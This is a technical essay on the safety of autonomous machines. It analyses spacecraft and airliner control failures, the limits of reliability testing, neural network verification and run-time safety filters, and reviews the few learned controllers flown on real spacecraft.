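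4. A check found that the radar disagreed with the motion sensors. After five seconds the software used the radar data anyway, because landing without radar was impossible.
5. The negative altitude met the condition for dropping the parachute and then the condition for switching off the thrusters.

The thruster rule used the lander's energy, which for each kilogram is

energy = g × altitude + ½ × speed²

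where g is the strength of gravity, about 3.7 m/s² on Mars. The thrusters had to stop when this number fell below a threshold, which makes sense for a lander that is low and slow. But an altitude of −3.6 kilometres contributes about −13,000 joules per kilogram. The lander would have had to be moving at more than 160 metres per second for the total to reach even zero. The thrusters therefore stopped after three seconds instead of 30, and Schiaparelli fell 3.7 kilometres and hit the ground at about 150 metres per second.

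The project had assumed that the flag would last 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured its duration when the sensor was delivered. At 150 degrees per second, a 15-millisecond flag adds an error of about 2 degrees, while an error of 165 degrees takes over a second to build up. Tolker-Nielsen concludes that the landing would probably have succeeded with the shorter flag. In that case, nobody would have learned that the parachute simulation was wrong or that the software had no check for an impossible altitude.

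The Japanese company ispace lost its first Moon lander, Hakuto-R, in April 2023. As the lander crossed a crater rim, the ground below dropped by about 3 kilometres and the measured altitude jumped. The software classified the jump as a sensor fault and ignored the sensor from then on. According to ispace, the lander's estimated altitude reached zero when it was really about 5 kilometres up. It kept descending slowly until it ran out of fuel and fell.

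The rule that rejected the sensor was meant to protect against a hardware fault, according to Engadget's *Japan's ispace says Hakuto-R crashed because it got confused by a crater*. SpacePolicyOnline's *Japanese Lunar Lander Hakuto-R M1 Failed Due to Software Error* reports that the rule failed because ispace had changed the landing site in 2021 and its simulations did not adequately represent the terrain on the new route.

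On both landers, two sources of information disagreed, and the designers had decided in advance which one to treat as wrong. That instrument was working in both cases. Schiaparelli's designers had planned for a faulty radar but not for a faulty attitude estimate, and Hakuto-R's had planned for a faulty altimeter but not for a cliff.

### An engine limit set too low

A correct measurement can also trigger the wrong response. On 20 December 1998, NASA's NEAR Shoemaker spacecraft fired its main engine to match speeds with the asteroid Eros. The onboard software was programmed to abort the burn if sideways acceleration exceeded a limit. The engine's normal startup jolt exceeded it, so the software shut down a healthy engine almost at once.

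NEAR should then have settled into a safe state. But the commands for recovering from an aborted burn were incomplete, and the spacecraft lost control of its attitude. It was out of contact for about 27 hours, and its thrusters fired thousands of times, using about 29 kilograms of fuel. Investigators identified the low limit and the missing command, but never fully explained what followed. NEAR had enough fuel in reserve to try again and entered orbit around Eros in February 2000, about 13 months late.

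The false alarm alone would only have caused a delay. The recovery commands posed the greater danger. Spacecraft normally use them only when something has gone wrong, so they are rarely tested in flight.

### A guard with the same fault

NASA's Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology (DART) spacecraft was meant to approach a small satellite in Earth orbit in April 2005 and manoeuvre around it without human help. (It was unrelated to the DART that struck an asteroid in 2022.) Its navigation software miscalculated its position and speed, and it wasted propellant on unnecessary corrections. It had already bumped into the satellite when it ran short of propellant and began to retire, about 11 hours into a 24-hour mission.

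DART had a collision-avoidance function, but it did not act because it used the same faulty navigation data, which indicated that the satellite was not dangerously close. This is a shared-cause failure, in which one fault disables both a system and the protection against that system's mistakes.

Suppose navigation fails on one mission in 1,000, and a separate guard misses one such failure in 100. If the two are independent, an unprotected failure occurs once in 100,000 missions. But if the guard relies on the same wrong position, it misses every such failure, however carefully engineers have tested its logic, and the rate returns to one in 1,000. The European cargo ship's safety unit avoided this weakness by using its own sensors and computers.

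### A thruster with no effective time limit

The US spacecraft Clementine had finished mapping the Moon and was due to visit the asteroid Geographos when an onboard computer malfunctioned on 7 May 1994. A thruster fired for about 11 minutes, until it ran out of fuel, which left the spacecraft spinning at about 80 revolutions per minute and unable to visit the asteroid.

None of the limits still working closed the valve. A time limit in the main software is of little use if the computer running that software fails. The limit has to run on separate hardware, such as a simple timer that cuts power to the valve unless a working computer keeps resetting it.

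### Could a person have stepped in?

| Case | Time between first fault and harm | Nearest person | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiaparelli | About 2 minutes | On Earth, at least 6.2 minutes for a reply | Signal delay |
| NEAR Shoemaker | Seconds | On Earth, many minutes for a reply | Signal delay, then loss of contact |
| Hakuto-R | Until the fuel ran out | On Earth, about 2.6 seconds for a reply | Recognising the error and overriding the software |
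| Clementine | About 11 minutes | On Earth, seconds for a reply | The computer that handles commands was faulty |
| DART | Hours | On Earth, a fraction of a second for a reply | The spacecraft could not receive commands |
| Qantas 72 | 2 minutes | In the cockpit | No warning identified the cause |
| 737 MAX | Minutes | In the cockpit | Repeated activations and confusing warnings |

Distance ruled out timely human help only for Schiaparelli and NEAR. Schiaparelli hit the ground before news of the sensor problem could have reached Earth, even with Mars at its closest. DART is the strongest case for human help. Its controllers saw signs of trouble with navigation and fuel use but could not send it commands, because its designers had left out human supervision that the mission could easily have included.

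It is less clear whether a human could have saved the Hakuto-R lander. Someone watching the raw measurements might have realised that it was still in the air, because it reported an altitude of zero but no contact with the ground. To land it, that person would also have needed access to the rejected data, a way to restore them, and enough remaining fuel.

The two airliner cases show that a person can be present without having supervised control. On Qantas 72, switching off the faulty unit's air data would have prevented the first pitch-down, but the crew had no instruction to do so and no reason to suspect that the unit could affect the flight controls. The ATSB judged that most crews would have done no better. In December 2008, the same fault appeared on another Qantas A330, whose crew had new instructions from Airbus and switched off the air data after 28 seconds.

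A computer could also have carried out that instruction, once engineers knew what to write. The first crew's actions are harder to automate. The captain noticed that the airspeed and altitude were fluctuating on his display but steady on the others, so he flew by the other instruments. After the pitch-downs, the crew did not know the cause, but they treated the aircraft as unreliable and landed at the nearest suitable airport.

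### What the remedies can break

Engineers have good remedies for most of these failures, but each remedy adds a rule that can also be wrong.

**A second sensor** reveals an error but not which reading is false. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and ignores the readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. If each sensor fails on one flight in 1,000, MCAS with one sensor could wrongly push the nose down on one flight in 1,000. With two independent sensors, that would require both to fail on the same flight, which happens on one flight in a million, but MCAS would be unavailable on about two flights in 1,000.

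Shutting off an automatic function when two sensors disagree is reasonable on an airliner. The FAA's tests found that the 737 MAX met the requirements for stall behaviour with MCAS off, and the pilots can carry on flying. A lander that stops using its altitude readings because two instruments disagree will crash unless it has a third source or a way to land with less information.

The sensors also have to fail independently. If one failure in 20 affects both, perhaps because the same workshop miscalibrated them, both fail once in 20,000 flights instead of once in a million.

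**Voting** among three sensors usually means taking the median. If the readings are 50.6, 2.3 and 2.3 degrees, the median is 2.3, and the false value has no effect. The A330's computers used the median for most measurements, but for angle of attack Airbus had them average sensors 1 and 2. Sensor 1 is on the left of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 are close together on the right. If the aircraft slips sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 can be wrong in the same way, which makes the median wrong even though sensor 1 is correct. Averaging sensors 1 and 2 reduced this problem, but it required extra filtering, and that filtering had the 1.2-second gap.

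**Plausibility checks** reject values that cannot be true. Tolker-Nielsen recommends several for future landers, such as checking that altitude is not negative and that it does not drop from 3.7 kilometres to below ground in one second. Either check would have exposed Schiaparelli's error. The report also recommends comparing measurements with the timeline expected before the flight. That check is riskier, as happened when Hakuto-R's software rejected its altimeter's readings because they differed from an expected value.

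Designers also have to decide how long to ignore a suspect sensor. The A330 waited 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next value unchecked, while Hakuto-R never accepted its altimeter's readings again. A better rule would readmit a sensor after several consecutive readings that fit one another and the machine's known motion. Hakuto-R's altimeter would probably have passed this test soon after the lander crossed the cliff, because its readings would again have been falling at about the lander's rate of descent.

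Software that detects an impossible value also needs a way to respond. Tolker-Nielsen points out that Schiaparelli's radar could have helped work out which way was down, and that a suitable backup mode might have landed it safely even after the attitude error. However, engineers would have to write and test such a mode for a situation that may never arise.

**Limited authority** restricts how much a protection can do, so that a false alarm is survivable. The revised MCAS acts once for each period of high angle of attack, and it stops while the pilots still have enough elevator movement to control the aircraft. The A330 had a similar safeguard below 500 feet. Its stall protection acted there only if a high angle-of-attack reading lasted at least two seconds, and the computers rejected any single unit that was wrong for more than one second. Brief errors like those on Qantas 72 could not have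 triggered the stall protection just before landing.

Limiting a controller's authority or making it wait before acting makes its response to a real emergency weaker or later. For example, an aircraft about to stall at 400 feet has to wait two seconds for help from the software. Limited authority also relies on someone or something else to do the rest. On an airliner the pilot does it, but a machine operating on its own needs a backup controller.

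**A one-minute time limit on thrust** would have saved about 90% of the fuel Clementine wasted, assuming the thruster burned fuel at a steady rate. But the same limit would ruin a long burn to enter orbit, and NEAR's experience shows how harmful an unnecessary shutdown can be. The limit has to change with the phase of the mission, which gives operators another setting to get wrong. A minimum burn time might have kept Schiaparelli's thrusters running, but it could also push a lander that had already touched down back off the ground.

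The best combination of limits and fallbacks depends on whether the machine can carry on safely without the protection. If it can, as the 737 MAX can without MCAS, the protection should switch off when its sensors disagree. A lander can't safely go without protection during its descent, so its designers should spend more on independent measurements and on backup modes that accept a rougher landing.

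### Which lessons apply to learned controllers?

Using a neural network instead of the hand-written controller would not by itself have prevented these accidents, because most of the errors were in the state estimate, the limits or the recovery commands. A network that received Schiaparelli's estimated altitude of −3.6 kilometres would have had no better information about where the ground was. Failures with a shared cause would also be just as dangerous.

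Simulation errors are more serious with a learned controller, because it is trained as well as tested in simulation. Schiaparelli's engineers tested their software with an unrealistic parachute model, and ispace tested Hakuto-R without the right terrain. If these landers had used learned controllers, the networks could have learned to rely on gentle parachute openings or smooth ground, and they would have scored well in tests run in the same simulation.

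A learned controller that has practised thousands of landings with saturated sensors and sudden jumps in altitude might handle those faults better than a short list of rules would, but engineers have to think to simulate them. Schiaparelli's team expected the lander to swing too slowly to saturate the sensor, so they did not treat saturation as a danger and would have had little reason to include it in training. Nobody had anticipated the pattern of false readings on Qantas 72 either.

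A network is also harder to repair. Once investigators had found the 1.2-second gap, Airbus could redesign that part of the logic and explain why the same accident would not recur. Because a network has no such rule to correct, engineers would have to retrain it and test the whole controller again, since retraining might remove a bad response but change others that had worked.

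## What can be proved or measured before the machine is sent?

How long engineers need to test a retrained controller depends on how rare its failures must be. Suppose failures arrive at random at a steady rate of λ per hour. The chance of getting through T hours of testing without one is

P(no failure in T hours) = e^(−λT)

After a clean test, engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced such a clean run less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, so the bound is roughly

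λ ≤ 3/T

A controller that runs for a year without failing has shown only that it fails less often than about once every four months. To show a rate below one failure per billion hours, it would have to run without failing for 3 billion hours, or some 340,000 years. A single failure in that time would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

The same rule applies to single events. About 300 landings without a crash put the chance of a crash below 1%, and 3,000 put it below 0.1%. That may be good enough for an uncrewed lander. The enormous numbers come from airliners, where one design carries passengers for millions of hours.

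### Where the billion-hour target comes from

The target began as a division sum. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that if aircraft systems cause a tenth of accidents, the historical record works out at four such accidents per 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted to do better, so they set the objective at less than one per 10 million hours. They then assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 failure conditions that could kill people, and gave each an equal share:

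(1 in 10 million) ÷ 100 = 1 in 1 billion per hour

The figure applies to each failure condition separately, and the total of 100 conditions is an assumption. With 1,000 conditions, the same safety objective would require a limit of one failure in 10 billion hours for each.

Regulators never expected manufacturers to show this by flying. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1* (1982) acknowledged that some aircraft had become too complex for engineers to judge the effects of failures from conventional analysis, tests and past data, and it offered analytical methods to help. Those methods combine the measured failure rates of parts such as pumps and sensors. They suit software poorly because software doesn't wear out. Software fails because of design faults that are present from the start, and the time to failure depends on when it receives an input that exposes one.

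### Can faster or harder tests make up the difference?

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, examined the obvious ways to shorten the test. Their example required a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than one per billion hours. At that rate, a single test unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

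Another approach is to track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs, then extrapolate. In one experiment, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. At ten inputs a second, the mission allowed about 3 failures per million billion inputs. If the trend held, the program would reach that rate after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take 340,000 years. This figure matches the earlier one by coincidence. Across the six programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

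Two redundant controllers can be much more reliable than one, but shared mistakes limit the gain. Suppose two separately written controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, a rate that 34 test units could demonstrate in a year. If they fail independently, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in 1,000 comes from a mistake they share, they fail together once in 100 million hours, ten times too often for the airliner target. To rule out such shared failures by testing, engineers would have to run the pair for 3 billion hours. Butler and Finelli therefore reject independence as a starting assumption.

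They were also pessimistic about running tests faster than real time, because flight computers of their day had little speed to spare. That part of their argument is now out of date, since 10,000 processors each simulating a vehicle at 1,000 times real speed would get through 3 billion hours in under two weeks. But these tests measure the failure rate only in the simulated world. If the simulation leaves out something that wrecks the real vehicle once in a million hours, 3 billion simulated hours without a failure would not reveal it.

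Stress testing needs fewer simulations than random testing because engineers deliberately simulate rare faults. Suppose a lander's rotation sensor saturates once in 10,000 landings. If engineers simulate 3,000 landings with a saturated sensor and none fails, then saturation causes a crash in fewer than one landing in 10 million. Random testing would need 30 million simulated landings to show the same. This reduction depends on knowing how often saturation happens and on having thought to test for it, which Schiaparelli's team failed to do.

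Slow decisions are easier to test than fast ones. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, software that receives one input a day could reach their target in 1.3 years if a computer can test each input in a tenth of a second. A planner that chooses a rover's daily activities might come close to this if each answer can be checked as right or wrong that quickly, but the controller that steers the wheels could not. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* concludes that the reliability anyone can justify scientifically is "relatively modest".

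### Proving something about a network

A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. To verify a neural network, engineers choose a region of inputs and a condition on the output. A program called a verifier then tries to prove that every input in the region produces an output that meets the condition. It may instead find a counterexample or run out of time.

Take a network with one input x between 0 and 2 and two hidden neurons. Each neuron outputs its own sum if that is positive and zero otherwise:

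a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

command = a − b

The command must never exceed 1.5. The cheapest method is to carry ranges through the network. Neuron a lies between 0 and 2, and b between 0 and 1, so the command lies between −1 and 2. That is true but useless, because the method has forgotten that a and b depend on the same x. The verifier can do better by splitting the problem where b switches on:

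1. If x is at most 1, b is 0 and the command equals x, so it is at most 1.
2. If x is more than 1, both neurons are on and the command is x − (x − 1), which is exactly 1.

The command never exceeds 1, so the condition holds. This took two cases for two neurons, but 300 neurons could in principle need 2³⁰⁰ cases, a number with 91 digits. Good verifiers avoid most of the splitting by replacing ranges with sloping lines that depend on x, and by splitting only the neurons that matter.

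Progress has been fast. A standard test uses 45 small networks, each with 300 neurons, that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. When researchers first verified them, some proofs took days and others never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) allowed 116 seconds for each proof. The competition's largest network had 138 million adjustable numbers, or parameters.

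That headline figure is easy to misread, because the biggest networks come with the narrowest questions.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | What the verifier has to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | The label survives small changes to one chosen picture |
| Aircraft collision advice | 13,000 | 5 | The advice is acceptable throughout a stated range of encounters |
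| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A safety condition holds for every state in the vehicle's operating range |

An unsupervised machine needs the kind of proof in the last row. For machines that steer by camera, image recognition is also hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues include a picture classifier trained to be easy to verify. It labels 85% of its test pictures correctly, but a leading verifier could prove for only 60% that the label is correct and stays the same under tiny changes to the pixels. The verifier timed out on another 14% after 1,000 seconds each.

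Verifiers can also be wrong. In the previous year's contest, reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), the winner settled 2,575 problems without a recorded error. Three of the other six tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a counterexample, in 55, 5 and 2 cases. The tool with 55 is not claimed to give strict proofs. Some counterexamples broke the condition on one computer but satisfied it on another because the two rounded numbers differently. Many verifiers use exact arithmetic in their models, but every spacecraft's processor rounds. The differences are tiny and matter only close to a limit, so a small margin in the specification should cover them.

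### Putting the network in its vehicle

Even a perfect proof about the network covers only its commands. Whether a command is safe depends on what the vehicle does next, which changes the network's next input. To verify the whole loop, a program follows a set of states through time:

1. Start with every state the vehicle might begin in.
2. Calculate a set that contains every command the network could issue from those states.
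3. Calculate a set that contains every state the vehicle could then reach.
4. Repeat from the new set, and stop if it touches a forbidden state.

Each set has to be slightly too large because the exact set is usually too complicated to store. The next step starts from the enlarged set and enlarges it again.

Suppose a rover is up to 1 metre to either side of its planned line, and each second the controller steers it back by half its distance from the line. After ten seconds it is within a millimetre of the line. But if the verifier treats the correction as independent of the rover's position, it must allow for a rover 1 metre off the line being steered another half metre away. Its bound therefore grows to 1.5 metres after one second and 58 metres after ten. Real tools track most of this dependence, but they lose a little at every step.

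*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compared four such tools on 12 tasks. None of the networks had more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The tasks lasted between 0.4 and 40 seconds, and the longest task that any tool verified lasted 20 seconds.

| Task | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Steadying a cart with a swinging weight | 20 s | Three tools verified it |
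| Bringing a quadrotor to a set height | 5 s | Two tools verified it, in 33 seconds and 58 minutes |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 10 s | One tool verified it, with each starting range cut to 40% |
| Approaching another spacecraft | 40 s | No tool verified the full task |

Simulations suggest that the spacecraft's network behaves well. One team reported that its set of possible states "explodes over time", and Sasaki and colleagues blame the shape of the speed limit, which rises with distance from the target. There is also very little room for error at the start. At the near corner of the starting region, about 99 metres out, a spacecraft can start at up to 0.396 metres per second, and the limit there is 0.403. Another tool succeeded after the range of starting speeds along each axis was halved. Forty seconds is also a small part of the job, since a spacecraft that kept to the limit would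 need well over five minutes to cover those 99 metres.

Designers can make a network easier to verify. In a navigation task, a tool called CORA took 412 seconds to verify a network with ordinary training and 2 seconds to verify one trained on whole sets of states. The speedup is encouraging, though both runs cover only six seconds of driving.

Another kind of proof covers an unlimited period of operation. Engineers look for a set of states that the machine cannot leave in one step. If the machine starts in that set, it stays there after every step. The safety certificates in the competition work this way. Finding such a set is the hard part. The competition's examples have at most six variables, while a quadrotor needs twelve.

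### Proving the limit instead

Run-time assurance needs such a set too, but engineers can choose one without looking inside the network. When the vehicle approaching a wall brakes fully (a = −1), its measure of safety h changes at a rate of −2v(1 + a) = 0, so h stays constant. A vehicle that starts braking fully with h at zero or above therefore never reaches the wall. This proof holds for a neural network controller of any size.

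The proof still rests on assumptions about the brakes and the sensor, so a full safety case for the limit has six parts.

| Part | What engineers must show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The real vehicle never moves in a way the model rules out | Measurement |
| Safe set | Some available command always keeps the machine inside it | Proof |
| Backup | It reaches safety from every state in which it may have to take over | Proof, or a simulation on board each time |
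| Switching logic | No unchecked command reaches the actuators | Proof about the code |
| Timing | A safe command is ready by every deadline, even if the software stalls | Analysis and tests on the flight processor |
| Sensors | The error never exceeds the margin that the check allows for | Measurement and monitoring |

Changing only the timing assumption can reverse a verification result. In the competition, three tools verified a network that swings a pendulum into position, using a model in which the network issues a command every twentieth of a second. A fourth tool used a model in which the command changes continuously and showed that the same network fails. Mehmood and colleagues give the controller a deadline and use a default command if it stops responding. They also suggest running the controller on separate hardware so that it cannot crash the computer that checks it.

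The 3/T rule also applies to the rows that rest on measurement. No one can show by testing a distance sensor alone that it will stay within its 1-metre margin in all but one of a billion hours. Relying on these measurements is still better than relying on tests of the controller, because the sensor and the brakes stay the same when the network changes, so years of data from earlier vehicles count. Engineers can also add a second sensor of a different kind.

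### Does the controller's complexity stop mattering?

Hobbs and colleagues point out that the proof is equally hard whatever the controller. The same proof covers a cautious controller and an aggressive one, but the two differ in how often they depend on its assumptions. Suppose the brakes or the sensor perform worse than the proof assumes on one in every 1,000 approaches to the limit. A cautious controller that reaches the limit once in 1,000 hours will crash about once in a million hours, while an aggressive one that reaches it ten times an hour will crash about once in 100 hours.

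A learned controller may well be aggressive, because it is trained to maximize a score and the fastest route often runs close to the filter's limits. Engineers can measure this before launch by counting how often the filter intervenes in simulation, and they can train the controller to stay further from those limits.

The check is also harder to verify if a neural network supplies its state estimate. When a network estimates the distance to the wall from camera images, the check is only as good as that network, and networks that process images are the hardest to verify. Giving the check its own simple sensors avoids this problem.

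### The deadlock on Deep Space 1

The safety check is also software, as is everything that passes commands around it. In May 1999, NASA's Deep Space 1 handed control to Remote Agent, AI software that planned the spacecraft's activities, carried them out and diagnosed faults. On the second day, the part that carried out the plans stopped because two of its processes were waiting for each other. Operators ended the run after noticing that the engine had not shut down on schedule. A shorter run later that week met the experiment's goals.

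The fault was a gap between two steps:

1. Process A checks whether an event has happened. It has not.
2. Process B announces the event.
3. Process A goes to sleep until someone announces the event.

The announcement has already happened, so A never wakes, and B eventually needs something from A. The steps almost always run in a harmless order. If the wrong order occurred once in 10,000 runs, a team that ran 300 tests would have a 97% chance of missing it.

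A model checker finds such faults by trying every order in which the processes' steps can run. Two processes of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, which a computer handles easily. Three such processes can interleave in about 5.6 trillion ways, so engineers usually check a simplified model of one part at a time. In 1997, NASA researchers did this for one part of Remote Agent and found five errors. Its developers agreed that testing would have missed them. Nobody had modelled the neighbouring part, which later failed in flight. After the failure, a second team applied the same method to that part and soon found the fault, which had the same form as one of the five errors from 1997.

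The method worked both times, which makes a strong case for formal analysis of concurrent software. The case also shows the risk of checking only part of the code, since someone could have searched the rest for the same kind of error once the first study had found it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed extending this approach to AI systems in general, under the name "guaranteed safe AI". In their scheme, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification in that model. The proof may limit the probability of harm rather than rule harm out. For the vehicle and the wall, the world model is the equation of motion, the specification is "never reach the wall", and the proof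 takes a few lines.

Critics such as Andrew Dickson reply that the proof is only about the model. For the harms people fear most, such as engineered diseases, they say nobody has a remotely good enough model or could measure the starting conditions. Defenders answer that an inexact model can work if it allows for more than will really happen, as a safety filter does when it assumes the worst disturbance within a range. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro add that AI could find proofs too long for people to work out, and a simple program could check them.

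Both sides have a point, and which is right depends on the machine. For decades, engineers have trusted the equations that describe two spacecraft drifting near each other, and a modest allowance covers what those equations leave out. A parachute opening at twice the speed of sound is much harder to model, as Schiaparelli's engineers discovered. For a rover on unknown sand, a model that allowed for everything the sand might do could rule out any movement. The proposal therefore suits some space missions better than the general-purpose AI systems its supporters mainly have in mind.

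Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in 2024 with Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. Under the plan, AI would help people write the world models and proofs, and a "gatekeeper" built from them would control what another AI system may do, for example in running an electricity grid.

### If proofs become cheap, what is left?

Writing a machine-checked proof about software used to take specialists years. AI models can now write long proofs of this kind, and a small, trusted program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the model. Verification tools are also getting easier to build. A team at Stony Brook University used Claude Code, an AI programming assistant, to build Vibecheck in two months, and it came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition.

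Vibecheck is an AI-written verifier rather than an AI-written proof. The competition's organisers check any counterexample a tool reports by running it through the network to see whether it breaks the condition. They have no such test when a tool reports that a condition holds, so a mistake shared by every tool can go unnoticed. They partly guard against this by including problems whose answers they already know, some with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches rarely find them. If a tool also produced a checkable proof, the organisers could verify its claim that the condition holds.

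The docking proof would remain an open problem even if proofs took little work to write, because the sets of states grow too large whoever writes the software. AI might still help by finding a set of states that the spacecraft cannot leave, which would make the step-by-step calculation unnecessary.

For a hand-written filter or switch, however, writing the specification is already the harder part. Sometimes engineers even lack a language for stating what they want. Until 2026, the competition's standard format could not express a condition that compared two runs of the same network, such as "if the other aircraft is closer, the advice must not become weaker". The competition for networks in vehicles still describes its conditions in plain text files.

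Leaving something out is the greater danger. Schiaparelli's rule for stopping its thrusters and NEAR's rule for aborting its burn both worked exactly as written. Proofs that the code followed those rules would have succeeded without preventing either failure. For Qantas 72, however, the requirement that one faulty sensor unit must never pitch the aircraft down is easy to write, and a model checker that tried every timing of false readings could have found the 1.2-second gap.

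The Qantas requirement describes an outcome, while the other two describe what the software should do internally. A wrong rule is less likely to pass as correct when the requirement describes an outcome, but checking that kind of requirement takes a model of the vehicle and its faults, and somebody has to decide which faults to include.

Engineers can at least test a specification before they rely on it. They can put a deliberate error in the controller, such as reversing the sign of a command, and check whether the proof fails. If it still succeeds, the specification doesn't cover that error. They can also try a controller that does nothing. A rover that never moves will satisfy every rule about ledges, slopes and collisions, so if it passes the whole specification, a requirement that the rover do its job is missing.

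## How far have learned controllers been tested on real spacecraft?

Few learned controllers have flown on real spacecraft. They eventually need flight tests because proofs and simulated tests depend on a model of the spacecraft. Lu and colleagues searched the literature available up to October 2026 and sorted 203 papers by the kind of test each one reports.

| Main test reported | Papers | Share |
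|---|---|---|
| In orbit | 3 | 1.5% |
| Physical testbed, such as a model spacecraft floating on air | 4 | 2.0% |
| Hardware in the loop | 5 | 2.5% |
| Flight processor or flight software | 2 | 1.0% |
| Many randomised simulations, or conditions outside the training range | 52 | 25.6% |
| Detailed physics simulation | 6 | 3.0% |
| Simplified or unspecified simulation, and other cases | 131 | 64.5% |

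Each paper counts once, in the first row that fits it, and the order of the rows is not a ranking of quality. A paper that reports thousands of randomised simulations and a single laboratory test appears only under physical testbeds, so the lower rows undercount simulation work. Even so, 93% of the papers are in the bottom three rows.

A test in orbit counts here only if the trained policy ran on board and used real measurements to influence control or mission decisions. An experiment on the European satellite OPS-SAT tested software, interfaces and some wheel commands in flight, but it doesn't count because it didn't test the AI algorithm itself. Some laboratory tests have a similar gap. In one formation-flying study, eight model spacecraft on air bearings followed paths computed beforehand, so the network never steered them live.

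The three papers from orbit describe two flights, because two of them cover the same experiment on the International Space Station. This count excludes a CubeSat flight that Hobbs and colleagues described in October 2026. A CubeSat is a small satellite built from standard 10-centimetre units.

### Closing the gap in stages

Hobbs and colleagues blame the shortage of flights on a "trust gap". Operators don't trust a controller that has had little testing, so they rarely let it fly. Hobbs and colleagues propose replacing the simulated parts with real ones in stages. Each stage exposes some of the simulation-to-reality gap, the difference between how a controller performs in simulation and on the real machine.

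| Stage | What is real | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple simulation | Only the algorithm | Poor training and unusual cases that cause failure |
| Detailed simulation | Only the algorithm | Effects of actuator limits and of other subsystems |
| Processor in the loop | The flight computer | Timing and communication problems |
| Hardware in the loop | Also the control board, wheels or sensors | Problems with physical components |
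| Robotic emulation | Moving robots that stand in for spacecraft | Effects of real noise, cameras and contact |
| Flight | Everything | Whatever the other stages missed |

At every stage of testing, the controller's commands must affect what it observes next. Engineers often test spacecraft software on recorded data, which stay the same whatever the software commands. If a network commanded a turn that was 20 degrees too large, the recording would continue as if the turn had been correct. In a closed-loop test, the network would observe the 20-degree error, and engineers could see whether it recovered.

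The CubeSat team ran thousands of simple simulations, ten tests with the flight processor and eight with added hardware. The processor tests showed that the network was sending new pointing commands before the satellite had settled from the previous ones. They also exposed an error in how the software calculated those commands.

Hardware bench tests can also include broken equipment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) reports turns on a satellite's test bench, both with all three wheels working and with one failed. Hobbs and colleagues have not yet injected faults at this stage, which is a significant omission because safety mechanisms exist mainly for abnormal conditions.

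Drones can stand in for spacecraft in emulation tests of tasks such as inspecting another spacecraft. A computer simulates the orbits and the drone copies the motion at a reduced scale, such as 1 metre for every 1,000 metres and one minute for every hour. At that scale, a drone drifting at 1 centimetre per second represents a spacecraft drifting at about 17 centimetres per second. Dunlap and colleagues' docking task had a speed limit of 24 centimetres per second at 10 metres, so a small wobble in the laboratory could use up most of that limit. Drone tests therefore severely test how a controller and its limits handle noise, but they are weak evidence about orbital motion, which still comes from the simulation.

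The CubeSat team skipped emulation because its controller did not use cameras.

### Three flights, one real intervention

The three networks that flew had different amounts of control over their machines. A safety mechanism is known to have taken over on only one machine, Astrobee, a robot inside the space station.

| Flight | What the network commanded | Safety mechanism | Did it act? |
|---|---|---|---|
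| Astrobee, May 2025 | Force and torque | Switch to the standard controller | Yes, once |
| InnoCube, October to December 2025 | Torque of three reaction wheels | Monitor that shuts the controller off | No |
| CubeSat | Directions for other software to follow | Run-time limits | Results left to later work |

### InnoCube

*LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a small neural network that turns InnoCube, a 4.2-kilogram satellite that two German universities developed and launched in January 2025. Once a second, the network takes 39 numbers as input, including the pointing error, rotation rates and wheel speeds, and sets the torque of the three wheels. The calculation takes 38 milliseconds on the satellite's 40-megahertz processor.

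The team first flew the network on 30 October 2025, during a pass over the ground station. The flight software capped wheel speed and torque well below the levels used in the network's training. The network still brought the satellite to within 1 degree of its target in 114 seconds.

For the later flights, the team trained the network further with those caps in the simulation. They also added a penalty for rotating faster than 10 degrees per second about any axis. A monitor called the Safety Cage would shut the controller off at 20 degrees per second, and the penalty was a soft constraint meant to keep the satellite well below that hard limit.

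In December, the satellite ran lists of turns without live supervision, for at most 15 minutes at a time. A turn succeeded if the error stayed below 1 degree on all three axes for at least 15 seconds.

| Test | Learned controller | Conventional controller |
|---|---|---|
| Seven turns, all but the first identical | 7 of 7 | 3 of 7 |
| Six different turns | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

These results are good evidence that a network trained entirely in simulation can point a real satellite, but poor evidence that learning beats conventional control. InnoCube's original mission never needed pointing more accurate than 17 degrees, and its engineers had not tuned the conventional controller for high performance, whereas the network had trained for the 1-degree target. The conventional controller also completed every turn when the tolerance was relaxed to 1.8 degrees in the first test and 2 degrees in the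 second. Djebko and colleagues present the conventional controller's results only as context.

Thirteen successes are also few. If the turns were independent, they rule out with 95% confidence only a failure rate above about 21%.

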